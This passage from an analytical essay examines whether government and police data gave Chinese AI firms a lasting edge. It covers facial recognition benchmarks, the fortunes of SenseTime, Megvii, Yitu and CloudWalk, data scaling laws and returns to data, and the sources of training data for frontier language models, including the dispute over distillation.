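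The winners making news in 2026 came from elsewhere. NEC (2026) announced that it had come first in four of eight main identification categories, with an error rate of 0.06 per cent among 12 million people. The announcement doesn't give the false match rate, so this figure can't be compared with the strict 2018 results. By August, Idemia was claiming first place in most identification tests, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). Singal (2026) reports in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose up the identification leaderboard in September.

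China therefore had some of the world's best facial recognition developers from at least 2018 to 2024, but foreign companies could match them without access to Chinese street cameras. Those companies may still have had other government data. NEC, for example, sells to local governments and has its technology in about 300 airports. Losing first place also doesn't mean that Chinese software got worse, since taking part is voluntary and a company may stop submitting its best work.

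The tests are also an imperfect way to judge the value of police video. The main 2018 dataset consisted of fairly well-controlled portraits, but street video should help most with faces that are turned away, blurred or badly lit. The success of the Shenzhen research institute also shows that China's strength in the field was not confined to companies.

### Four companies after the boom

SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk became known in China as the "four little dragons" of AI. They all did well in the NIST tests, but high accuracy did not reliably make them good businesses.

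SenseTime listed its shares in Hong Kong in December 2021. Its annual revenue rose from about RMB3.0 billion in 2019 to RMB4.7 billion in 2021, then fell to RMB3.8 billion in 2022 and RMB3.4 billion in 2023. The company recovered by moving into generative AI, which brought in about 80 per cent of its RMB2.91 billion revenue in the first half of 2026.

SenseTime also reported its first profit in that half-year, but without investment gains it would still have made a loss. Its facial recognition business had shrunk. Everything outside generative AI brought in only about RMB0.6 billion in six months, compared with RMB4.7 billion in the whole of 2021, when SenseTime was almost entirely a computer vision company.

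CloudWalk listed in Shanghai in May 2022. Its revenue fell from about RMB1.1 billion in 2021 to about RMB0.4 billion in 2024, and it kept losing money. Yitu applied to list in Shanghai in 2020 and withdrew the following year. Megvii applied in Hong Kong in 2019 and later in Shanghai, but withdrew its Shanghai application in November 2024. Outsiders know less about the finances of Yitu and Megvii because neither company listed, which would have required it to publish regular accounts.

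These outcomes weaken at least the stronger form of the industry claim. Police demand and government data may have helped create capable companies, but none of the four built a large and reliably profitable business on facial recognition. Customers may still have gained a lot, because when many suppliers sell similar products, competition can lower prices and pass most of the benefit to buyers. Those gains will not appear in the suppliers' accounts.

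### Why the boom ended

#### Public customers

At SenseTime, the timing suggests that the decline began with public customers. Revenue from its city management business fell from about RMB2.1 billion in 2021 to RMB1.1 billion in 2022. The company's total revenue fell by less because its other businesses grew slightly overall.

Some customers were also slow to pay. In mid-2026, 46.3 per cent of SenseTime's receivables, the money that customers owed it, were more than three years old. Those bills date from before mid-2023, when generative AI was still a small part of the business, so most probably came from older computer vision work. City governments probably owed much of the money, although the age of the bills does not show who the debtors were. The percentage may also be high partly because newer customers paid on time, which would leave the old debts as a larger share of the total.

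This is a weakness of relying on the state for growth. Contracts gave firms revenue and perhaps data, but a supplier that waits years for its money must borrow or raise capital to pay its engineers. The same local budgets supported government venture capital. According to Beraja and colleagues, the number of new government funds fell from an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018 to 115 a year afterwards, largely because of the weaker economy and stricter rules. A local government short of money could therefore both delay its payments to an AI firm and invest less in the industry.

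#### American sanctions

In October 2019 the US government put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. Biometric Update's *U.S. drops Entity List hammer on Chinese facial recognition unicorns* reports that they were listed for alleged involvement in human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The government added CloudWalk in May 2020, shortly after the company raised $250 million, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics providers among Chinese companies added to U.S. Entity List*. Biometric Update's *Megvii, Yitu among companies slapped with fresh U.S. sanctions* reports that by early 2024, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk were also on a Pentagon list of companies that may support China's military.

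The sanctions made it harder to buy advanced chips and raise foreign money, but they do not explain the timing of the decline well. SenseTime's revenue rose by more than half in the two years after 2019. Chinese companies also kept doing very well in the NIST tests, so the sanctions did not quickly damage their accuracy.

The sanctions may have done more harm to the companies' prospects abroad, but even before them, high accuracy did not guarantee access to the American market. The State Department chose Idemia to screen passport applications in 2018, citing its accuracy compared with other suppliers that were neither Russian nor Chinese, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*.

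#### A crowded market

Suppliers' facial recognition products also became more alike. Once several suppliers can find almost every good photograph in a database of millions, a small improvement in accuracy matters little to most customers. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes narrowing gaps between suppliers and more competition over performance at large scale and in real conditions. Police demand is also limited, because a city with a working system needs maintenance and upgrades rather than a whole new system.

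Saturation probably made the industry less profitable, but its effect is hard to separate from that of weak public budgets because both reduce the number of new contracts. Contract records could help to distinguish them. If saturation was the main cause, purchases should have fallen most in cities that already had extensive systems. If weak budgets were the main cause, purchases should have fallen most in cities with the worst finances, whatever systems they already owned.

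#### The move to language models

The decline began too early for language models to have caused it. SenseTime's revenue was already falling in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. But language models probably prolonged the decline of facial recognition by giving investors and engineers a more promising field to move to. They also gave SenseTime a way out of a weak market.

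Most plausibly, public spending weakened while competition was already making better accuracy less valuable, and generative AI then drew resources away. Sanctions made each of these problems harder to manage. This account fits SenseTime best and may not apply equally to the other three companies.

### What carried over to generative AI

Investment in facial recognition can remain useful even if that business shrinks. Engineers who train vision models learn to prepare large datasets, run many processors together and diagnose failed training runs, all of which also helps with language models. SenseTime opened a large computing centre in Shanghai in early 2022, before the rush into generative AI, and could use it to train models and serve customers in the new market.

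People also took their experience elsewhere. Yan Junjie, a former vice-president of SenseTime, founded MiniMax, one of China's best-known developers of generative AI. Such moves benefit the country but don't appear in a count of SenseTime's own products. For the same reason, a company's decline can make the loss to its country look larger than it is.

It is less clear how much of this gain came from police contracts. City management brought in almost half of SenseTime's revenue in 2021, so public customers helped pay for its staff and equipment. But the company was losing money, and investors covered the difference. A well-funded company with private customers might have trained the same engineers and bought the same processors.

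Experience in surveillance was also not necessary for success with language models. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, grew out of a hedge fund that had its own engineers and computing capacity. Finance, like surveillance work, could supply useful skills and machines.

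## When more data helps, and when it stops helping

Kai-Fu Lee estimated that Chinese internet companies had roughly ten times as much data as their American rivals. A tenfold lead in data makes a product less than ten times as good, because each additional unit of similar data improves a model less than the one before. These diminishing returns to data are regular enough for researchers to describe with a formula.

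### The power law

L(D) = E + A × D^(−b)

L is the model's error on new examples, and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however much data the developer had, for instance because some faces are too blurred for anyone to identify. The rest, A × D^(−b), is the reducible error, where A sets its scale and b sets how quickly it falls as D grows.

If b = 0.3, doubling the data multiplies the reducible error by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, a cut of about 19 per cent. Halving the reducible error takes about ten times as much data, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. A developer who starts with one million images needs about nine million more for the first halving and 90 million more for the second.

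The power law describes only the middle of the curve. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a model trained on very little data does no better than a best guess, and that with a great deal of data its error settles close to E.

Suppose one company always has ten times as much data as its rival. In this invented example, b is 0.3, the reducible error with one unit of data is 20 per cent, and E is 0.1 per cent.

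| Rival's data | Leader's data | Rival's errors per 10,000 searches | Leader's errors per 10,000 searches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,010 | 1,012 | 998 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 512 | 262 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 136 | 73 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 42 | 26 | 16 |

The leader has half the rival's reducible error in every row, but the gap shrinks from about 1,000 errors per 10,000 searches to 16. A shop would hardly notice the smaller gap, but a police force running a million searches a day would get 1,600 fewer errors a day with the leader's system, so a small lead can still be worth paying for.

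Face recognition with good portraits is about 99.9 per cent accurate, which already puts it near the bottom of the table. In 2019 NIST attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injury and poor images. More portraits of the ordinary kind would do little to fix these errors.

Developers can also improve their systems without more data. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says that it has cut its errors in NIST's visa and border test by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. With b at 0.3, a company relying on data alone would have needed more than five times as much data to achieve that reduction, so better methods probably account for much of the improvement.

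### How quickly error falls

The best-known measurements for language models come from Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained in 2022. DeepMind estimated b at 0.28, and a later replication estimated it at 0.37. Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that the true value is one third for all language models of the current design. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted a separate curve to each size of Chinchilla model and found that most values of b fell between 0.3 and 0.6.

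For robots, Sartor and Thompson's *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) extracted 131 usable estimates from 327 papers. Their average is close to the figure for language, but the estimates differ greatly between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

| Task | Estimate of b | Cut in reducible error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Language, original Chinchilla estimate | 0.28 | 48% |
| Language, replication | 0.37 | 57% |
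| Robots, average of all estimates | 0.28 | 47% |
| Robots, tasks like those in training | 0.39 | 59% |
| Robots, unfamiliar tasks | 0.16 | 30% |

The robot figures are rough. Many of the underlying experiments tested only three or four amounts of data, and Sartor and Thompson leave out results in which more data didn't help at all or helped unusually fast. They also quote a much lower figure for language, 0.076, from earlier research, but it describes the whole error, without first subtracting E, so it is not directly comparable with the other figures.

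The variety of data matters as well as the volume. In a robot study that *Physical AI* (2026) reviews, performance kept improving as researchers added new objects and surroundings, but extra demonstrations in the same surroundings stopped helping after a point. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) gives a mathematical reason, proving for a simple class of models that b = 2s / (2s + r). Here b is the exponent that sets how quickly error falls as data are added, r measures how repetitive the data are, and s measures how smooth the pattern to be learned is. If s is 0.2, raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers b from 0.44 to 0.33.

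Liu and Gore think the mechanism is different, and that better data lower A without changing b. That would still be valuable, because when b is one third, cutting A by a fifth helps about as much as doubling the amount of data. On either account, a camera in a new kind of place should help more than another camera on the same corner.

A curve can also flatten because the model is too small. Generalist AI, a robotics company, trained models on more than 270,000 hours of robot data. According to *Physical AI*, its models with about a billion parameters stopped improving, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that as the computing budget for driving software grows, the developer should enlarge the model one and a half times as fast as the dataset. A state that supplies data to firms without enough processors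 may therefore see returns flatten early.

Steady improvement can also be slow. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that a robot's success rate on unfamiliar tasks rose from 17.1 per cent with 300 hours of data to 44.1 per cent with 30,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The failure rate therefore fell by only about a third with a hundred times as much data. Most of the gain came after 5,000 hours, as one would expect if the model began on the early plateau, though the researchers did not hold computing power constant.

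In the Chinese contract study, recorded camera density was about 75 times higher for data-rich contracts than for data-scarce ones. If usable footage rose in proportion and the firms had no other data, a curve with b = 0.3 would imply about 73 per cent less reducible error. Missing purchase records make the ratio unreliable, but the study clearly compares a lot of video with very little, in years when software still performed poorly on street footage. The commercial gain it found is therefore a poor guide to what another thousand cameras would add in a city that already has tens of thousands.

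### Why data alone cannot sustain growth

In the simple formula that Jones and Tonetti use, every tenfold increase in data raises output by the same percentage, without limit. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, reach a different result because they treat data as a means of prediction. A firm has to choose a production technique before it knows which one will be best, much as a retailer has to stock its shops before it knows what people will buy. The best choice depends partly on conditions that drift over time, which data help to forecast, and partly on chance. In the simplest version of the model:

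expected quality = Ā − 1/Ω − σ²

Suppose a firm's product would have a quality of 10 if the firm chose perfectly, and the variance due to chance is 1. More data makes the firm's forecast more precise. Raising that precision from 1 to 10 lifts expected quality from 8 to 8.9. Raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 0.09, and no amount of data can lift expected quality above 9.

Data alone could sustain growth only if perfect forecasts made unlimited output possible and nothing that matters to production were random. Farboodi and Veldkamp consider both conditions unrealistic.

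They allow one exception, for research. If data help a firm discover improvements, and each improvement permanently raises the quality of its products, growth can continue. So what government data are used for matters as much as the amount. Footage can make a shop camera more accurate only up to a point, but health records that lead to a new treatment may also help researchers find the next one.

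Old data lose value in this model because conditions change. After one period, the precision that a firm's existing data provide falls from Ω to 1 / (ρ²/Ω + v), where ρ is how strongly conditions persist and v is the variance of new changes. If ρ is 1 and v is 0.5, a precision of 2 falls to 1 and a precision of 100 falls to 1.96, so a lead of fifty to one shrinks to less than two to one. Rapid change therefore favours whoever keeps collecting data, and makes a large archive less of an advantage by itself.

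### When data attract more data

The opposing argument is that a lead in data can grow by itself. A firm with more data makes a better product, which brings in more customers, whose use of the product generates more data. Farboodi and Veldkamp's model contains this feedback loop too. A small firm entering a market of established ones can accumulate knowledge slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again once data are plentiful. A firm that never gets past the first slow stage stays small because it makes too few sales to learn much.

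The accelerating stage appears only if the product sells at a high enough price, adopting data doesn't cost the firm too much, and physical production has strongly diminishing returns. Otherwise, returns to data diminish from the start. A new firm may also have to sell at a loss to collect data, as Amazon did when it lost $2.8 billion in its early years. A police contract could help a start-up through that period, since it brings in revenue and possibly footage before the firm has any private customers.

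Even a working loop may not keep rivals out. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, show that this depends on the shape of each firm's learning curve, how much data each already has, and what customers expect. It also depends on whether one customer's data improve the product for others or only for that customer. In a related policy article, they say these loops are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as a telephone becoming more useful as more people own one.

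Web search provides a direct test, because Google has far more users than Microsoft's Bing. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's internal records to estimate how its results improve with data. They calculate that if Bing had Google's data, people would click on a result in 24.8 per cent of new searches instead of 23.5 per cent. In an experiment, they also reversed the order of Bing's results for some users. Bing's market share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect may be zero. The loop therefore looks weak, since data seem to improve the product only a little and customers seem to respond only a little to its quality.

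Allcott and colleagues describe their estimate of the value of data as more speculative than the rest of the study. Bing also already has a lot of data, so the result applies better to mature products than to a start-up with almost none.

Police footage doesn't fit the theory well, because the amount depends on how many cameras a city has installed, not on how many consumers like a firm's software. Better software brings a firm more footage only if it wins the firm more police contracts, and a police force may instead choose its supplier for price or personal connections.

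### What carries over to other tasks

Sartor and Thompson's figures for robots give a rough measure of transfer, the extent to which training on one task helps with another. Ten times as much data removes about 59 per cent of reducible error on familiar tasks and 30 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Even the unfamiliar tasks in these studies involve a robot handling objects.

Transfer depends on whether two tasks need the same patterns. Street video and shop video share many of them, so training on one helps with the other. Street video does little for reasoning or programming, which language models learn mainly from text and code.

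Data collected in one setting can help a model in another. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model on video that people had filmed from their own point of view, and robot hands performed better the more of this video the model was trained on. The amount of data can determine whether mixing sources works. *UniWAM* (2026) found signs that human and robot data interfered with each other in small collections but reinforced each other in large ones. Waymo has tried using records of how other road users behave to improve its own vehicle's driving. Street cameras film the same kind of behaviour, so their footage might help too, though a fixed camera's view of a junction is very different from a moving car's.

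Military AI is a harder case because a government may try to use company data for weapons. *Messier than Oil*, a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines whether China or the United States has a data advantage in military AI. It concludes that China's access to commercial data is unlikely to help much in military operations, because operational systems need data from the environment where they will work, and developers have little ability to transfer commercial data or models to them. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the study, gives the example of a self-driving tank on ground broken up by shells, which would gain nothing from records of city traffic.

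That conclusion is persuasive for sensors and vehicles, where the surroundings differ so much. It is less persuasive for military work that resembles civilian work, such as managing warehouses or maintaining lorries, and CSET accepts that commercial data have some military use. For operations, the most relevant data come from the battlefield. Taddeo, Kot and Nebe point out that government defence agencies have historically collected and managed most of these data, which makes this one of the clearer cases of data that only states hold. A country that has not recently fought a war may have little battlefield data, even if it has many cameras at home.

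Like Sheehan, CSET objects to comparing countries by how much raw data they have. In a given application, the country that first has data ready for experiments has the advantage. This means the data are stored digitally, cleaned, labelled and in a form suitable for training. Goldman and Grossman (2026) go further in *From Data to Victory*, arguing that armed forces should compete over the whole process of collecting data, building models and putting them into working systems.

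A head start in preparing data helps most in the early years. Suppose two countries prepare data at the same rate, but one starts five years earlier. After the later country's first year, the early starter has six times as much data and, with b at 0.3, about 42 per cent less reducible error. After the later country's tenth year, the early starter has one and a half times as much data and about 11 per cent less reducible error. To keep a larger lead, it would have to prepare data faster than the later country, or use the early years to gain something else, such as customers or combat experience.

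### A test for a lasting edge

For companies, Hagiu and Wright proposed in Harvard Business Review that customer data are a good defence against competitors when they have lasting value, belong to one firm, lead to improvements that are hard to copy, or produce insights that the firm can use quickly. A similar test for countries has four conditions:

1. No other kind of data or method does the same job.
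2. The task keeps changing, so that fresh data matter.
3. More data still bring a worthwhile improvement.
4. Rivals cannot buy, collect or simulate similar data.

A country that meets only some of these may still have a lead, but competitors have a way to reduce it.

#### Policing

Ordinary face matching fails the test, because more good portraits now improve accuracy very little and companies in many countries already match faces well. In March 2026, Biometric Update listed the American company Paravision and the Slovak company Innovatrics among the most accurate developers in NIST's verification evaluation, alongside China's CloudWalk.

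Street video does better. Faces at steep angles remain a separate problem. A new algorithm from the American company ROC ranked fourth on mugshots but 14th when one of the two photographs showed a face turned 45 degrees or more. New cameras and places also keep changing the task.

It is less clear whether rivals can simulate such images. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) describes an artificial training set that, with several million images, produced higher accuracy on five standard tests than CASIA-WebFace, a widely used collection of real faces. On one harder test, its accuracy was still lower even with 12 million images. Generating artificial faces also requires real ones. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), a generator trained on 52,000 real images produced 20,000 distinct identities, while one trained on 360,000 produced up to 200,000. A rival without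 police footage can therefore partly make up for the lack with artificial faces, and a state with a lot of footage could use it to generate more training images.

#### Health

Health records come closer to passing this test. Treatments and diseases change, and a simulation cannot show how patients will respond to a drug doctors have only just begun to prescribe. Additional records may quickly become less useful for common conditions, but a large population provides cases of rare diseases that a small country may never see. This advantage is limited because every country has patients, and several smaller countries could pool their records. A model trained on one population may also work less well on another.

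#### Satellite imagery

Recent satellite images matter because crops, roads and buildings change, but private operators sell such images and many governments have their own satellites. A government is more likely to gain a lasting advantage from records of what the images show. A ministry that sends inspectors to note what is growing in each field has labels that a company could not obtain by buying more images. Classified images may also have no commercial equivalent.

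#### Robotics

Robot data meet the second and third conditions. Homes and factories vary endlessly, and Sartor and Thompson found that the best success rate in each experiment averaged only 67 per cent. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that the number of demonstrations a robot needed rose exponentially with the precision the task required.

But rivals can collect their own robot data. Generalist AI, a private company, has 270,000 hours, nine times the largest amount in the *GE-Act 2.0* experiments. Rivals can also use substitutes, such as the first-person human video in *EgoScale* or simulation, although robots trained in simulators often struggle in real rooms. A government that pays for large robot datasets could speed up its own industry, but it would not have the natural monopoly that a police force has over footage from its cameras.

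## What frontier models learn from

Developers train frontier models in stages, using different data at each. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. In later stages, it learns to follow instructions, solve problems and use other software. Government data could help at any stage, but developers hardly mention it in what they publish about training.

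### Text and code from the web

At each point in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. If the model gave that token a probability of p, its loss is −ln p. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1, and raising that probability to one in four lowers the loss to about 1.4. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on almost anything people have written.

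Developers of frontier models usually start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists two datasets that the American chip company Nvidia made from it, one with 2.5 trillion new tokens of English and another with 428 billion tokens of code. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia added 173 billion tokens of recent code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Nvidia releases these datasets for others to use. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a South Korean model, cites Nvidia's data for both pretraining and later stages.

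The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest large models on more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company prioritized scientific papers and technical reports, and removed mass-produced web pages because too much machine-generated text can make a model worse.

Other developers publish totals of a similar size, including Moonshot, another Chinese company, in *Kimi K2* (2025); Nvidia in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026); and SK Telecom of South Korea in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A university in Abu Dhabi gives the fullest account of its data in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

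| Model | Country of developer | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, larger version | China | 33 trillion |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | United States | 25 trillion |
| *Kimi K2* | China | 15.5 trillion |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest version | United Arab Emirates | 15.1 trillion |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | South Korea | 8.2 trillion |

The totals are only roughly comparable because developers tokenize text differently. *Neurograf v1* (2026), the report on a Romanian model, therefore gives the size of its corpus in words and characters. The table also omits the strongest American models, whose developers do not publish these figures. Still, nothing in the table suggests that developers in any one country use an order of magnitude more or less text than the others.

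Books are harder to trace. SK Telecom lists them among its sources and built software to recover Korean text from PDF files. But descriptions like these give the kinds of text used without naming publishers, so readers can't tell what a developer licensed and what it simply downloaded.

### Text that models write

Moonshot noted in *Kimi K2* that high-quality human data were becoming scarcer. Developers have responded by using models to write training text, called synthetic data. A model might rewrite a muddled web page, work through a mathematics problem step by step, or translate an article. Nvidia's new Common Crawl collection, for example, includes rephrased pages and translations into English. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the main K2-Horizon corpus are synthetic.

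Synthetic text can partly replace specialised material. Nvidia made a synthetic legal collection and added it to a smaller model's pretraining data. The model's average score on a version of LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Courts and legislatures write much of the original legal material, and Nvidia may well have started from published laws and judgments, but it apparently needed no unpublished government data.

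### Tasks and places to practise

After most of pretraining, developers train on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. The K2-Horizon team used about 1.9 trillion tokens at this stage, including long documents and records of agents at work. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web and editing files, to complete a task.

Some of the training data for later stages comes from paid experts. Xu (2026) describes in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* how American data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay software engineers and management consultants to label and evaluate examples, then sell the results to developers for millions of dollars. They also recruit mathematicians to annotate proofs and lawyers to mark up briefs.

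In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples by attempting tasks. If it tries eight times to repair a faulty program and two of the repairs pass the program's tests, training makes the steps in those two attempts more likely and the steps in the others less likely. The developer has to supply the task, an environment in which to attempt it and a reliable way to score the result. For K2-Horizon, the environment could be a sealed-off computer, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated customer. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists environments for mathematics, science, programming, search and the use of software tools.

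Many of the environments used to train AI agents are artificial. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) examined technical reports on five leading Chinese models and found that synthetic data, rather than records of real activity, formed the core of their reinforcement learning for agents. DeepSeek has also reduced its need for experts. For tasks that a program can't score, it has the model judge answers against written criteria, using only a small set of human annotations.

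Customers are another source of data. When a programmer accepts one of a model's suggestions and deletes another, the model's developer learns which was better. Developers that belong to a large technology company can also use data from its other businesses, as Google does with YouTube for Gemini.

### Where government data appear

Official text reaches frontier models mainly because governments publish it, and programs that collect web pages pick up laws, court rulings and statistical reports. The Romanian corpus is unusual in having a separate count for such material. Institutional and administrative text makes up 9.1 per cent of its 92.4 billion words, or about 8.4 billion words. That is roughly 12 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of 1 per cent of what DeepSeek used. Published official text is clearly a small share of training data by volume, though Romania is a small country and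 good material can matter more than its share suggests.

Governments also write for the public. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*, Pierson and Wang's August 2026 analysis for the New York Times, describes a study suggesting that American chatbots rely heavily on Chinese state media when they answer in Chinese. It also describes WanJuan, a free dataset from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers subjects such as history, law and medicine. Developers anywhere can use either source, so neither is exclusive to Chinese companies.

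DeepSeek's description of its pretraining data names no government archive. This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek used none, since a broad phrase such as "other high-quality categories" could cover almost anything. Moonshot disclosed even less when it launched Kimi K3, its largest model, in 2026. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the company had not revealed its training datasets or methods. If a Chinese developer had trained on hospital records or police reports, outsiders would probably not know.

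K2-Horizon offers a better test because its developers released the pretraining data. In the team's comparison with four other open models, including the Chinese GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3, the largest K2-Horizon model came first or second on most agent and coding benchmarks. It did worse on expert-level science. A team can therefore get close to leading open models without secret state archives of its own. This evidence is incomplete because other models wrote much of the synthetic text, and nobody outside those models' developers knows everything they learned from.

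### The case against a Chinese advantage

Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and visited most of China's leading AI developers in 2026, argues that China has "no advantage whatsoever" in data for general-purpose models. These models learn mostly from the internet and structured office work, and China's large population doesn't help much with either. A Chinese researcher told Xu's group how much he loved Common Crawl, the same archive that American developers use.

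The open web contains much less useful Chinese than English. Pierson and Wang describe the datasets behind today's systems as overwhelmingly English. A lot of everyday Chinese writing sits inside apps, where web crawlers can't reach it, and Xu adds that the Chinese internet sometimes shrinks. (Censorship removes some text and discourages people from writing more.)

This is a good reason to doubt that China has an advantage, but it doesn't put Chinese developers far behind, because they can download the English web too. Before the later stages of training, DeepSeek's larger model scored 90.1 on MMLU, a widely used English test of general knowledge, and 90.8 on CMMLU, a Chinese one. The questions differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they give little sign that the language of its sources held the model back. Developers can also translate information from one language to another.

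The Chinese state and Chinese technology companies hold enormous amounts of other data, but Pierson and Wang report that departments and companies keep it in separate silos. Xiaomeng Lu, a director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told them that developers therefore struggle to find enough useful data, and called removing domestic obstacles to data flows "China's top priority". The National Data Administration published a plan earlier in 2026 calling for the silos to be broken up. The need for such a plan is evidence against the idea, popular in 2019, that Chinese companies could already use everything the state collected.

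Expert data are a clearer weakness for China. Xu found no data industry there comparable to the American one. One team told his group that it had tried Chinese suppliers and given up because their data were poor and unreliable. China has plenty of engineers and mathematicians but lacks companies that can recruit them, check their work and sell it.

Xu expects this to change because the business has low margins and is easy to enter. That seems right, and it makes the expert-data market a poor basis for a lasting American lead. The market may also matter less as models do more of the grading, although people still have to notice when the grading model is wrong.

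### The dispute over distillation

A developer short of expert examples can get some from a stronger model. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, which means training on their outputs. Anthropic sells competing products and doesn't allow its models to be used this way.

Xu sees distillation as a quick way to make up for a shortage of data. He considers the most valuable outputs to be reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model produces before its answer. A few thousand good traces can show a student model how to approach a kind of problem, and a developer can get them far faster than it could hire specialists to write them. Xu points out that all three accused companies are independent. Developers inside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can use their parent companies' data, so they have less need for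 distillation, though Xu doesn't rule out that they use it.

In their technical reports, two of the accused companies describe other sources for this kind of material. Moonshot describes a large system for generating agent data, along with practice in real and artificial environments. DeepSeek describes distillation, but from its own models. It first trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then combined their abilities in one general model by minimising:

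L = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from a teacher's, and wᵢ is the weight DeepSeek gives to specialist i. The student writes an answer, the relevant teacher supplies its probabilities at each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

This method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the text it produces, so DeepSeek could not have used Claude or ChatGPT as a teacher in quite this way. But a company can also train on another model's text, and DeepSeek could have done that with an American model at an earlier stage, so its account of the final stage doesn't rule out what Anthropic alleges.

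If the accusation is true, it weakens the claim that China has better general-purpose data, because companies with a rich domestic supply would have less reason to take the risk. It doesn't prove that Chinese companies lack data altogether, since distillation may be cheaper. Lu and Xu both present distillation as a response to scarcity, and that explanation fits the difference between independent developers and those with large parent companies.

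Xu also writes that a student model can never be more capable than its teacher, but this is true at most when distillation is used alone. DeepSeek's general model learns from several specialist models, and reinforcement learning can improve a student further once it has learned the basics. Xu himself expects skilled developers to eventually build better models than the ones they copied.

American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor built a coding model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose parameters are free to download. SK Telecom also used open models, stronger than its own, to write some of its training data. Open release reduces the national advantage of having an exclusive dataset. If a Chinese developer improved a model with government records and then published its parameters, foreign companies could build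 on the improvement without access to the records.

### The case for a Chinese advantage

Most developers already have the material discussed so far. Someone who argues that China has an advantage could reply that this material is running out or becoming less useful for getting ahead. On this view, once everyone has used the public web, the next improvement has to come from data that isn't on it, and China has a lot of that data.

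Consumer platforms are one possible source of a Chinese data advantage. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, has a huge collection of video and its own AI developers. Xiaomi makes phones, home appliances and cars, and can learn how people use them. Xu, who calls the Chinese advantage a myth, considers these companies' data at least as good as Google's or Apple's. This is a serious concession, but it suggests parity among technology giants more than a national lead.

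The argument is stronger for industrial data. Xu accepts that China has an advantage in manufacturing and supply chains, because so much of the world's production takes place there. An agent that plans a production line could learn from records of machine faults, late deliveries and failed inspections. American developers can't easily get equivalent records because the US manufacturing sector is smaller, and many of the details never appear in web text.

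Government records might help in a similar way. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with outcomes that a developer can check, and public administration produces many of them. Tax offices have records of which returns were wrong, hospitals of which diagnoses later tests confirmed, and courts of which rulings survived an appeal. A state could turn these records into practice tasks for models, perhaps inside its own systems so that the records never left. This would be a much better use of government data for general AI than training a language model on street video.

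It is hard to show that such practice improves a model outside the office where it took place. Learning to check Chinese tax returns might make a model more careful with long documents in general, or might teach it only Chinese tax law. The first result would support the frontier claim, while the second would support an advantage in one field. Developers can also invent similar tasks without real files, as they already do for software and customer service. The argument is plausible, particularly for work that people rarely describe in public, but no developer discussed here has reported using government records this way.

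### Algorithms and computing power

Data are one input to frontier models, alongside algorithms and computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress.

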